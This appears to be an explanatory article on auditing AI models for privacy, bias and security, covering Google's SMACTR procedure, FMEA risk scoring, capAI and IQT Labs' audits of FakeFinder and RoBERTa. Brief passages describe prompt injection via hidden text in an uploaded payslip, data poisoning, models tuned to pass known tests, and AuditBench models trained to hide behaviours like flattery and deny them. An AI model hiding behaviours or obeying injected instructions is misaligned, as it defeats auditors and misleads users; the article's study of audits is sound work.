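# Auditing and testing AI models during development for privacy, ethical and security problems

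## What an AI audit is and where it fits in development

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI model, or of the organisation that builds it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from patterns in example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so an examiner cannot learn what it will do by reading the code alone. Developers, consultancies, academics and regulators carry out audits. They look for leaks of personal data, unfair or harmful behaviour, and weaknesses an attacker could use. Some audits begin during the model's development, others years after its release.

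The term "audit" came to AI from two older practices. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against records that the company must hand over. From the 1960s, social scientists in the United States developed a different kind of audit to test from the outside whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. In a typical study, researchers send out two equally good CVs under names that suggest different ethnic origins and compare the replies. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, describes an early computing case. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from the search results of SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines had built for travel agents. After they compiled the evidence, the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display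 bias". Britain's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit pointed out in *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) that people were using "audit" to mean both reviewing compliance and probing outputs. A thorough audit of an AI model usually needs both.

### Audits, tests, red-teaming and certificates

A test is a single measurement of how a model behaves. Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, based on an application form and a credit history. The bank lends to applicants whose estimated risk falls below a cut-off. An analyst tests the model by running 10,000 old applications through it and finds that it would approve 60% of the men and 48% of the women.

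Evaluation is a broader term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the largest AI developers, uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation running it. The bank's analyst might also measure the gap at other cut-offs, or among applicants with equal incomes. To decide whether a gap of twelve points is acceptable, the bank also needs a criterion, such as a fair-lending law or its own written policy. An auditor uses the test results and other evidence, such as data records, interviews and minutes of meetings, to report whether the bank meets that criterion.

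Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as attackers and search for failures. At the bank, staff might pose as fraudsters and discover that a certain invented job title gets a weak application approved. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, Bogen (2025) distinguishes searching for unforeseen harms, which needs a broad mix of testers with free rein, from checking a particular safeguard, which works better with specialists and a fixed protocol. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends combining red-teaming with other forms of testing and evaluation. Other methods are useful because a red team can prove that a flaw exists, but may find none only because it ran out of time.

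Certification is a public attestation. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a guide from the British technology ministry, defines it as an independent body's confirmation that a product, service, organisation or person has met an objective standard. The assurance it gives depends on what the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, dates from December 2023 and covers policy, roles, competence, supplier oversight, monitoring and internal audit, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). A bank could meet all these requirements and still use a loan model that turns down too many women.

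Finally, assurance is the justified confidence that evidence gives to someone who did not gather it, such as the bank's regulator or a customer. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "assurance" for constructive examination throughout development and "audit" for a more punitive look at results, mostly after release. Brundage and colleagues call both auditing. Bogen found that people use all these terms interchangeably, so a buyer who hears that a model "passed an audit" has little idea what anyone did.

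The criteria are still being developed. NIST, the US standards agency, published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as a first public draft in August and took comments until October. It has also been drafting proposals for formal standards on testing AI and documenting models and datasets.

### What an auditor can collect at each stage

Development begins with the bank deciding whether to use a model at all, what it should predict, and whether the result would improve on its current loan officers. There is no model to test yet, but auditors can already read the business case, the minutes of the meeting that approved it, and any assessment of who might be harmed. DSIT lists impact assessments and compliance audits as usable from this stage. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of data-protection checklists, likewise recommends starting the data protection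 impact assessment in the design phase rather than when the product is finished.

Then the bank collects data. An auditor can examine the records, where they came from, the legal basis for using them, and which groups have few records. A lender's records show repayment only for the people it lent to. If the bank's officers once refused most applicants from one district, the records contain almost no evidence of whether people there repay.

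In training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until its predictions fit the data. An auditor can use the code and settings, saved snapshots of the model from different points in training, and the logs of each run as evidence. The auditor can learn more from records of the versions the team tried and dropped than from the version it kept. If a rejected version was almost as accurate and had half the gap between men and women, the auditor will want to know who rejected it and why.

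Checks before release produce test results, and an auditor should ask for the test data and scoring rules needed to repeat the tests. Approval emails show who signed off and which faults they knew about. At release, the model becomes part of a larger system, with a cut-off, a web form and staff who can overrule it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a walkthrough at this stage, in which the auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish. After release, the evidence includes system logs, complaints, incident reports and the update history. Brundage and colleagues drew up their list of evidence with the largest AI developers in mind, but most of it would also be useful at a bank.

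An auditor who relies only on documents can come away with too favorable a view. Kim and colleagues therefore have the auditor interview people in every role, from executives and developers to the staff who use the system and the communities it affects. The auditor also grades both the process and its results at each stage.

### Three kinds of problem

Privacy problems arise when a model reveals information about people. Suppose the bank also trains a language model on old correspondence to help staff draft letters. The model may store passages from those letters, which researchers call memorisation. A user who types the right opening words may then get back a former customer's name and debts.

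Ethical problems include unequal treatment, like the loan model's gap between men and women, and harmful output. Metaxa's group at the University of Pennsylvania audited chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for harmful output on abortion law. The researchers built a reference set of the law in every US state, asked the chatbots thousands of questions and scored the answers. Accuracy averaged about 78%, but ranged from 44% in North Dakota, where the law is restrictive, to 99% in Vermont. The group used national pregnancy data to estimate that over 1.3 million people could be getting wrong information at any given time, though nobody has counted how many people were misled.

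Security problems involve an adversary. In data poisoning, someone plants material in the training data to make the model misbehave. For example, a dishonest loan broker might give the bank invented records of borrowers who always repay. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a line of white text in an uploaded payslip instructing the bank's language model to recommend approval. An intruder can also steal the model's parameters, which creates a privacy problem as well because the thief can search the copy for memorised letters without the bank noticing.

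### Who audits, and how much they can inspect

The team that builds a model knows it best and can fix a fault the same day, but it is judging its own work. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call this kind of self-check an evaluation or assurance rather than an audit. A company can instead use a separate internal team, and in 2020 researchers at Google wrote a five-stage procedure for doing so. Both are first-party audits, meaning that the developer's own staff carry them out. The separate team's findings are more useful if the team is truly independent and has enough power to delay a release. Even then, outsiders tend to discount the findings, partly because companies rarely publish them, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?*.

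A third-party audit is an audit by an outside body with no stake in the result. Payment complicates this, because an auditor that depends on the developer for next year's contract has a stake. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and people who move between auditor and developer to observe a cooling-off period. Outside auditors also have less access than internal ones, and before release they can see the model only if the developer invites them or the law requires it.

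Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters, training data and code.

| What the auditor can inspect | What that allows with the loan model |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs (black-box) | Submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the decisions |
| Parameters and internal calculations (white-box) | Compute which small changes to an application would flip a decision; retrain a copy to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns |
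| Training data, code and documents (white-box) | Find groups missing from the data; trace a gap in approvals to a dataset or a design choice |

Definitions of "white-box" access differ on whether it includes the training data. Brundage and colleagues include it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, say that white-box access typically leaves it out, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify data, code and documents separately as "outside-the-box". Readers of a loan model's audit need to know which definition it uses, because the record of past discrimination is in the data.

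Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because the outputs are concrete evidence about the system being audited. Casper and colleagues agree that it is useful but consider it far from sufficient. There are too many possible inputs to try, a model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the test questions can tune the model's answers to them.

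More recent evidence complicates their case by suggesting that deeper access does not automatically help an auditor find more. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one hidden behaviour each, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid confessing it. They then gave an AI auditor ten guesses per attempt to identify the behaviour. In the main experiments, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best black-box tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts. Tools that read or altered the models' internal calculations helped on some models but made no difference or lowered the success rate on others. These results cover only one AI auditor with the tools of early 2026. They also do not weaken the argument for seeing data and code, because the white-box tools operated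 only on the models' internals.

Since access varies so much, an audit's conclusion means little without a statement of what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much auditors verify rather than take on trust.

### Auditing early, and its limits

Some faults are hard to fix after training. Training encodes the input data in the parameters, and *Auditing AI systems in practice* warns that removing a person's data afterwards is difficult without retraining the model from scratch, which is expensive and often infeasible. Other faults become hard to trace. If nobody recorded where the loan records came from, an auditor who has only the finished model may be able to measure the gap between men and women but never find its source. Verma and colleagues report that developers often treat such record-keeping as optional and a waste of time, so an early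 audit has some value just by making them do it. A bank that finds the gap a year after release will have wrongly refused people loans, and must go back to them as well as repair the model.

Kim and colleagues say that problems are typically easier and cheaper to fix when found early. This is plausible, but their trial did not measure it. They applied their method to two systems, a document-tagging tool that its owner had already shut down and a housing-allocation tool still in testing, and interviewed six experts. The trial gave early signs that the method can find problems specific to each system. They say it would take a long randomised study to learn whether systems improve as a result. The case for auditing early therefore rests mainly on how training works, and it is strongest for personal data.

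An early audit also examines a different system from the one customers will use. An auditor who approves the data in March has not seen the model that the bank releases in September, so Kim and colleagues recommend another review after each stage if resources allow. After release, developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. They also want new reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring in between.

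Audits before release cannot detect some harms. Diakopoulos notes that such audits rely on tests of expected use, and that certain effects become visible only over a long period. If the loan model is slightly too cautious about small shops in one district, some of them will close because they cannot get credit, and the closures will then enter the bank's records as evidence that lending there is risky. The 10,000 old applications cannot reveal this because they all predate the model's decisions.

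## Google's 2020 procedure for auditing a model while it is built

In January 2020, nine researchers from Google and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Google, published a procedure for auditing a model before its release (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*). They called it SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document or record from the project.

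They wanted the audit done internally mainly because employees could inspect the training data and unfinished versions of a model during development, and could persuade the company to abandon a product before anyone used it. Outside auditors mostly examined systems that were already in use, by which time any harm had begun. The authors accepted that internal auditing would slow development, and called the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

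Raji and colleagues proposed using the company's own published AI principles as the audit criteria, since no general standard was available. At least 63 initiatives had issued such principles by then, and critics complained that many were too vague to hold anyone accountable. SMACTR was an attempt to turn them into something an auditor could check. Raji and colleagues also hoped that a fixed procedure would make product teams more willing to accept bad news. Their evidence came from tax surveys, which suggest that companies respect an audit more when the auditors follow a set method, though engineers may react differently.

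The paper illustrates the procedure with an invented consultancy, Company X, whose five principles are transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. One of its two imaginary clients wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. The other, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles. A supplement contains most of the completed paperwork for the photo booth but no experimental results, so the example explains the method without showing that it finds real faults.

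### The five stages

| Stage | Who does what | Documents that result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product team supplies its plans and the company's principles; auditors ask who could be harmed | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Auditors interview engineers and managers and trace how the product came about | Map of the people involved; map of the development process; interview report; first list of possible failures |
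| Artifact collection | The product team hands over records of the data and model; auditors look for gaps | Audit checklist; datasheets; model cards |
| Testing | Auditors try to make the model fail | Test results; ethical risk analysis chart |
| Reflection | Auditors judge the results against the principles, then plan repairs with the engineers | Final risk analysis; mitigation plan; design history file; summary report |

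During scoping, the auditors study what the model is for and how similar products have fared at the company or its competitors, but they rarely work with the model itself. An internal ethics board also reviews the project. Raji and colleagues want its members to include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The photo booth seems harmless at this stage, since the worst likely outcome is an annoyed or excluded customer, whereas an error by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or split up a family.

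In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who made which decisions. They interview staff at length because a choice that looks sensible to one team, such as which dataset to use, can cause trouble in the finished product. They also look for value judgements hidden in technical settings. For example, a more cautious screening tool for child abuse misses fewer abused children but sends investigators to more innocent families. The auditors can't work out the right balance from an accuracy score, so they need to know who chose it and why.

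During artifact collection, the auditors mostly look for documents, which may be scattered across teams or may not exist. If a document is missing, they can order the product team to write it or write it themselves. Their checklist comes from aerospace, as does a warning that yes/no questions encourage box-ticking, so it is better to ask engineers to describe how they assessed a risk than to ask whether they did.

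The auditors focus their tests on the failures they ranked highest. For the photo booth, they might choose pictures likely to confuse the smile detector. For the screening tool, they would feed in varied family profiles and check whether the scores depend on details that correlate with race or income. In the invented example, the smile detector works less well for some groups that are rare in its training data, which threatens the principle of justice. Both products also raise a privacy risk, since the screening tool uses children's records and the photo booth uses faces.

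In the reflection stage, the auditors and engineers agree on what to fix. Raji and colleagues suggest retraining the smile detector on more varied faces, switching the smile trigger off unless the customer opts in, and telling customers how the booth stores their pictures. Company X could then approve the photo booth, but it might halt or cancel the screening tool. Company leaders make these decisions after seeing the auditors' findings, and the procedure does not give the auditors a veto.

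Retraining the detector with more older faces may also change how well it works on younger ones, because a machine-learning model learns from all its data together. The auditors would therefore have to repeat their earlier tests as well as check the repair. They would also need to decide how equal the results must be, which the paper does not specify.

Finally, the documents go into a design history file. The idea comes from the medical device industry, where manufacturers must keep records of how they designed and checked each product. If a photo booth later fails, an investigator can use the file to reconstruct what the team knew at launch.

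### Ranking the ways a model can fail

The list of possible failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that engineers have used on space shuttles and nuclear plants. NASA calls it a "bottom-up" technique, in which engineers ask how each component could fail, how the failure would spread through the system, and whether it could create a hazard. A full analysis needs a fairly detailed design, so an early one can only be preliminary. SMACTR's auditors therefore start theirs during mapping, update it after testing and finish it during reflection.

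Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out the usual steps:

1. List everything the system has to do.
2. For each function, list the ways it could go wrong, called failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur.
5. Identify how someone would detect the failure and score that too.
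6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

The calculation is:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score normally means that a fault is hard to spot, as on the University of Illinois' *FMEA Worksheet*. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale the other way round, but multiplying by that version would rank hard-to-spot faults lower. SMACTR's simpler risk chart combines only likelihood and severity, and grades each risk high, mid or low.

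The table below applies the three-score version to the photo booth. The failures are based on the paper's example, but the scores are made up for illustration.

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses people who smile differently, including some autistic customers | They cannot use the booth normally | 5 | 7 | 6 | 210 |
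| Detector misses more smiles on older faces | Older customers wait or give up | 5 | 5 | 7 | 175 |
| Booth keeps face pictures without consent | Customers lose control of sensitive data | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| Booth's owner treats smiles as proof of happiness | Owner draws false conclusions about customers | 4 | 3 | 8 | 96 |
| Shutter fires when nobody is smiling | Customer gets a bad photo | 2 | 6 | 2 | 24 |

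The last two failures would tie at 12 if the auditors multiplied only severity and occurrence. The detection score separates them because a customer sees a bad photo immediately, whereas an owner could misread smiles for years without anyone correcting the mistake.

The ranking also depends heavily on guesses. The unauthorised storage of pictures has the highest severity but ranks third. If the auditors raised its occurrence score from 3 to 5, its total would be 240 and it would rank first. Before launch, they may have no good way to choose between 3 and 5. A careful team would therefore examine every severe failure, whatever its total.

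Test results can replace some of the guesses. Raji and colleagues suggest estimating a failure's likelihood from how often it occurs in adversarial testing, a form of red-teaming. A tester who picks difficult faces will find more failures than would occur in ordinary use of the booth, so the auditors would also need a sample of typical customers to estimate how often customers would be affected.

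*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* contains a simplified FMEA of AI in a clinical workflow, which shows how much detection can affect a score. Hardware failure scores only 5, because it is rare and staff would almost certainly notice it. A wrong prediction from an unstable model scores 240, with 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection. The detection score is the maximum because staff have little reason to suspect a wrong answer that looks plausible.

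FMEA examines failures one at a time, so its users have to imagine for themselves how components might interact. In 2022, Rismani and colleagues showed 30 practitioners at six companies FMEA and a rival method that starts from the whole system and its feedback loops. The practitioners thought both methods could usefully structure work on social and ethical risks, but expected trouble fitting them into the industry's fast pace. These were first impressions given in interviews, not findings from using the methods. One of the researchers, Andrew Smart, had also co-written the SMACTR paper.

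### Datasheets and model cards as evidence

Much of the evidence in a SMACTR audit comes from datasheets and model cards, two kinds of document that were new at the time. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how the data was collected, whether it relates to people, and whether anyone carried out an ethical review. The name comes from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A model card describes how developers built a trained model, what they assumed, what the model is for, and how well it works for different groups.

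In the photo booth example, the smile detector learns from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Raji and colleagues filled in a datasheet for it using published studies. The collection looks fairly balanced by sex, at about 58% women and 42% men, but nearly 78% of the people in it are 45 or younger. An auditor who reads this knows to test the detector on older faces, even if its overall accuracy is high. The model card also lists the concern that someone might take a smile as a sign of real happiness, so the auditors can check whether Happy-Go-Lucky plans to use the smile data for anything besides triggering the camera.

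These documents help auditors decide what to examine, but they are also claims made by the team under audit. A model card may report results for men and women but leave out age because nobody measured it. Auditors should repeat at least some of the tests and compare the datasheet with the data itself. They should be especially careful with documents written late, since staff may have forgotten why they dropped an earlier dataset. If the auditors wrote a missing document, somebody else should check it.

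Some parts of this approach were adopted before the whole. VentureBeat reported in January 2020 that Google Cloud was already using model cards for some of its models. Two of SMACTR's authors, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, had worked on the model-card format, and Gebru had also worked on datasheets.

### Who sets the standard

Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the teams they examine, and warn that audits could become exercises in reputation management. An expert told Tech Brew (2020) that a company may have incentives to proceed with a flawed system and that its auditors may bring too narrow a range of views. Banks try to limit such conflicts by separating the people who build a model from those who test it. SMACTR also uses a dedicated audit team, but it relies partly on auditors being aware of their own biases.

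Even with independent auditors, an audit of this kind can be only as strict as the company wants, because the company writes the principles and chooses which products to audit. If Company X had left privacy off its list, storing customers' faces might not have counted as a failure. A vague principle such as "justice" could allow a detector that misses twice as many smiles on older faces, as long as the company considers that gap acceptable. The SMACTR paper deliberately leaves aside the choice of which products to audit.

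Raji and colleagues proposed company principles as a stopgap until better standards existed, and they describe internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks. The social impact assessment and the interviews also give auditors chances to find harms that the principles do not mention. Once auditors record such a harm, managers cannot easily claim ignorance of it, though they can still decide that it breaks no principle.

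Another possible remedy is to publish the principles. In *capAI*, a later audit procedure from researchers in Oxford and elsewhere, Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) argue that an audit can discourage "ethics shopping", or picking whichever principles justify what a company already does. They say it can do this by making the company state its principles in public, where others can criticise them. This would help outsiders notice that Company X had omitted privacy. But they could learn only from the findings that the auditors had interpreted "justice" generously, and SMACTR's auditors report mainly to people inside the company. According to Verma and colleagues, outsiders also doubt internal audits because organisations carry them out differently.

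The objection is weaker when the criterion comes from outside the company. A law can require a developer to examine privacy even if privacy isn't among the developer's principles. But if the developer's own staff still do the examining, the conflict of interest remains.

### Use since 2020, and later procedures

No company appears to have published an account of taking a product through all five stages. Some may have done so privately, but only surveys of company practice could reveal that. *Auditing Algorithms* (2020), a Dutch student thesis, used SMACTR on RobBERT, a Dutch language model, to explore whether the procedure could catch harmful effects early in development. Because this was a student project, it could not test what happens when an audit threatens a company's launch date.

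The procedure also depends on the company's cooperation. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the social network from the outside, using only the available part of its code. The auditors listed the dead ends they reached, and they compare this list to what SMACTR's mapping and artifact collection would produce without access to engineers or undisclosed settings. An internal auditor could ask an engineer about a missing setting, provided the company let the engineer answer.

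The clearest example of a related audit finding faults comes from medicine. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) adapted SMACTR for health care in *The medical algorithmic audit*. They gave hospitals a role alongside developers, because a hospital usually cannot change a model but can decide when and how staff use it. A hospital might, for example, tell staff to ignore the model's output on a type of scan where it often fails. Liu and colleagues kept FMEA but warned that its results can be incomplete and hard to reproduce. They value it because it makes people think through possible errors, and they do not treat its scores as settling whether a system is safe.

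They cite an example in which their co-author Lauren Oakden-Rayner and other researchers audited a model that detects hip fractures. According to *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), an editorial in The Lancet Digital Health, the audit found several conditions in which the model failed repeatedly. It also found that the model's sensitivity, the share of real fractures it detects, fell at the cut-off chosen in advance. The audit uncovered these barriers to clinical use before the model was used on patients. This is good evidence that such an audit can work, although it covers a single system and researchers carried it out, not a company's product team.

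capAI changed more of the original design. Floridi and colleagues wrote it to help developers show that they met the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft in 2022. The Act supplied an outside standard, though the first item still asks the company to define its own values. In practice, the law sets a minimum and the company decides what to add.

The capAI procedure has 40 items that follow a system from design through development, evaluation and operation to retirement. Google's SMACTR concentrates on the period before launch, while capAI also covers monitoring, complaints and what happens to the data when the company shuts the system down. Each capAI item lists the role responsible for answering it and the supporting evidence needed. For example, a data scientist has to describe how the model performs on extreme values and protected attributes such as sex or race. The next item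 requires an analysis of failure patterns, for which capAI suggests failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA).

Floridi and colleagues had also collected 106 cases of ethical failures involving AI. Half involved privacy and about 30% involved bias. The researchers trace both problems largely to the data, and four of capAI's items deal only with data.

capAI produces three documents. The full internal review stays confidential, although a company might have to disclose it in a legal dispute. A summary goes to a public EU database, and an optional scorecard tells customers about the system's purpose, values, data and governance. This gives outsiders more than SMACTR guarantees them, but the most revealing evidence remains private. Many items also ask only whether the company has documented or defined something, which brings back the danger of box-ticking. The required evidence helps only if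 someone reads it critically.

There is also little evidence about capAI's use. *Assessment*, an undated page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes it as still undergoing validation with firms. The final Act came into force in August 2024, so a company with the 2022 version of capAI has to check it against the adopted text (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). In December 2025, the British accountancy body ICAEW still expected the required assessments to take effect within two years (*How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments*).

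Both procedures rely heavily on documents, as *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) points out in a comparison of audit frameworks. It rates them as relatively mature but gives them low scores for how they collect evidence. Relying on documents is a bigger problem when a model changes often, because a single update can make a model card out of date. *AuditMAI* (2024) proposes having software collect most of the evidence, so that a new audit can begin soon after the last one ends. Software could collect test results and logs, but auditors would still have to interview the engineers.

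## IQT Labs' audits of three AI tools for ethics, bias and security

Between June 2021 and January 2023, a small team at IQT Labs audited three AI tools and published detailed accounts of the audits. No company appears to have published a similar account of using Google's full procedure. IQT Labs is a subsidiary of IQT, a not-for-profit that invests on behalf of the US national security community (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, *AI Evaluation Authorities*, 2024). The tools were FakeFinder, which predicts whether a video is a deepfake (manipulated with AI); RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019; and SkyScan, which photographs aircraft and labels the pictures. According to IQT Labs' *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* (2023), the team examined each tool for ethics, bias, security and user experience.

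IQT Labs staff had built FakeFinder and SkyScan, so the audits of those two tools were first-party. Another company had developed RoBERTa and released it for anyone to download. The team brought in BNH.AI, a Washington law firm that specialised in AI, to help with bias and legal risk.

### A framework made of questions

The team took its criteria from the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), a U.S. government guide for intelligence staff who buy, build or use AI. Its ten groups of questions cover topics such as a tool's purpose, the legal limits on its data, human oversight and upkeep. The framework is explicitly "not a checklist", and parts of it may not apply in every case. It treats only "undesired" bias as a fault, because agencies deliberately build some biases into their models, such as a focus on foreign targets.

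The auditors had three months to examine FakeFinder. That was too little time to answer every question in the framework rigorously, so they chose the groups of questions about purpose, human judgement, bias and testing. They had to work out how to answer these questions themselves, because the framework contains no test procedures or pass marks.

| Question in the framework | What the auditors devised or borrowed |
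|---|---|
| Who will benefit from the tool, and who will be at risk? | A grid of the people affected and the ways the tool could harm them |
| How much bias is acceptable? | A threshold from US discrimination law |
| Do the test data suit the purpose? | Videos labelled by hand; novels with the characters' names swapped |
| Has anyone tested every level of the software for security threats? | A search for known flaws in each component, a reading of the code, and trial attacks |

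Chadda and colleagues warn that frameworks of this kind, which describe what to test but not how, invite box-ticking. An agency could set a pass mark for each tool before testing begins, though a single mark would hardly suit a whole intelligence community, since a missed name may matter much more in one tool than in another. Here the auditors chose their own pass mark with BNH.AI's advice, so although their criteria came from outside, they had much of the freedom that Google's internal auditors had.

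ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, has since made following the framework or its successor a minimum safeguard. It also requires agencies to audit their AI periodically, including the hardware, software and data, although each agency audits itself. The official website now lists the framework as the *Super Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

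### FakeFinder's blind spot and uneven errors

FakeFinder combines six detector models that other teams built. Five were the top finishers in a contest Facebook launched in December 2019, and the sixth won a similar contest. Andrea Brennen, a designer, and Ryan Ashley, a software engineer, audited the tool between July and September 2021, while it was still a prototype.

They compared FakeFinder's claimed capabilities with its training data. In *AI Assurance*, Brennen and Ashley conclude that every fake in Facebook's training data was probably a face swap, in which one person's face replaces another's. Facebook had not told the contestants this, and nothing in FakeFinder warned its users. An analyst could therefore trust the tool on kinds of fake it had never learned to detect. The team later said that calling FakeFinder a "face swap" detector, preferably in the interface itself, would have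 removed the concern.

The auditors had reason to suspect bias, because Facebook researchers had reported that the contest's winning models worked less well on people with darker skin. BNH.AI tested two of the six models, Selimsef and NTech, on a small part of the contest data. The auditors had no record of the race or sex of the people in the videos, so they labelled both by eye and admitted that this might introduce its own bias. Hall (2022), one of BNH.AI's founders, points out in *What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias* that a deepfake can also combine a face and a body from different groups, and each then needs a label.

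BNH.AI first calculated the adverse impact ratio, here the rate at which a model flagged a protected group's faces as fake divided by the rate for White or male faces. It looked for a ratio above 0.8, the "four-fifths rule" of US discrimination law. Each model fell short only for South Asian faces compared with White ones, and IQT Labs suspected that the sample contained too few South Asian faces. BNH.AI then compared the models' mistakes and found that NTech wrongly flagged real videos of East Asian faces at 6.44 times its rate for White faces.

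The four-fifths rule could not detect that error, because wrongly flagging many East Asian faces increases the total flagged, which raises the ratio and helps the model pass. Lenders apply the rule to loan approvals, which applicants want, but a person in a genuine video does not want it flagged as fake. An auditor who applies a legal test to a new setting needs to check that a high score still means good treatment. The 644% figure compares error rates between groups and does not show how high either rate is. If NTech wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos of White faces, it would wrongly flag about 6% of genuine videos of East Asian faces.

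The auditors recommended correcting the bias before anyone relied on FakeFinder, testing the other four models, and repeating the tests while the tool was in use. In *Finding Deepfakes*, Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues (2025) add that uneven errors make a tool unreliable even where no discrimination law applies. They also warn that American racial categories may hide differences within the foreign populations that intelligence agencies mostly study.

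For the ethics part, Brennen and Ashley imagined an analyst sifting through videos found online. They drew an "ethical matrix", a grid with a row for each affected group and columns for autonomy, well-being and justice, and filled in how FakeFinder might affect each group. They began with six groups, including the analysts and the people in the videos. Then they showed the grid to a lawyer, a disinformation expert, an AI policy specialist and a media ethicist, all unconnected to the tool. Afterward they added media consumers and video producers, and considered missed fakes separately from false alarms.

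In their account of this exercise, also titled *AI Assurance*, Brennen and Ashley advise any organisation using FakeFinder to set in advance the confidence level a prediction must reach before staff act on it. The National Defense University later ran a classroom exercise based on the audit, in which military officers had to judge a video during an imagined crisis over Taiwan. Brennan and colleagues report that the group went ahead under time pressure and got it wrong. The exercise illustrates why a threshold is easier to agree on beforehand, though a single classroom session is weak evidence.

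The figures for FakeFinder describe detectors that are now several years old. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reported that detection tools still often underperform in real use, partly because of problems with fairness and context. Independent checks also remain rare. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compared six publicly accessible detectors and found few earlier evaluations of the tools that practitioners use.

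### RoBERTa, a model without a fixed use

RoBERTa was harder to audit because it is only a component that developers adapt for many different products, so the team first had to imagine a product. It chose a tool that finds the names of people and organisations in documents, a task called named entity recognition. Two data scientists, a quality-assurance engineer and a data visualisation expert joined Brennen and Ashley.

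The data scientists replaced the characters' names in 13 English-language novels, including *The Great Gatsby*, with names common in other languages. They measured recall, the share of the names that the model found, and divided the recall for each language's names by the recall for English names. IQT Labs' *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models* reports that they expected bias but found none by the four-fifths rule until they tried Saisiyat, the language of a small community in Taiwan. Saisiyat was not among the roughly 100 languages in the model's training data.

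The team chose the four-fifths rule because other researchers sometimes mistook random variation for bias. But the rule also allows gaps that an analyst would notice. Suppose the model finds 90 of every 100 English names and 74 of every 100 Arabic ones. The ratio is 0.82, so the model passes, even though the analyst misses 26 Arabic names and only 10 English ones. A larger sample would guard against random variation without allowing a gap of that size. The test also covered only foreign names in English prose, so it doesn't show how well the model works on documents written in Arabic or Russian.

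The auditors guessed that RoBERTa recognised names partly by familiar fragments, which would explain the Saisiyat result. Recall fell when they added a rare Saisiyat fragment to names from other languages, and rose when they added "son", a common ending in English surnames. The team called the rare fragment a "backdoor", although nobody had planted anything in the training data. An attacker would only have to alter the model's input, for example by adding odd characters to a name in a social media post.

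The same fragment also affected sentence completion. The auditors had a version of RoBERTa complete sentences about a named person carefully holding something, then used another model to score how positive the results sounded. With the fragment attached, the average score turned negative for names from almost every language tested. The auditors worried that software for ranking job applicants might penalise rare names in the same way, though they did not test any. They suggested countering the effect by adding "son" to names, and released a free scanner, Daisy Bell, so that others could check their own models.

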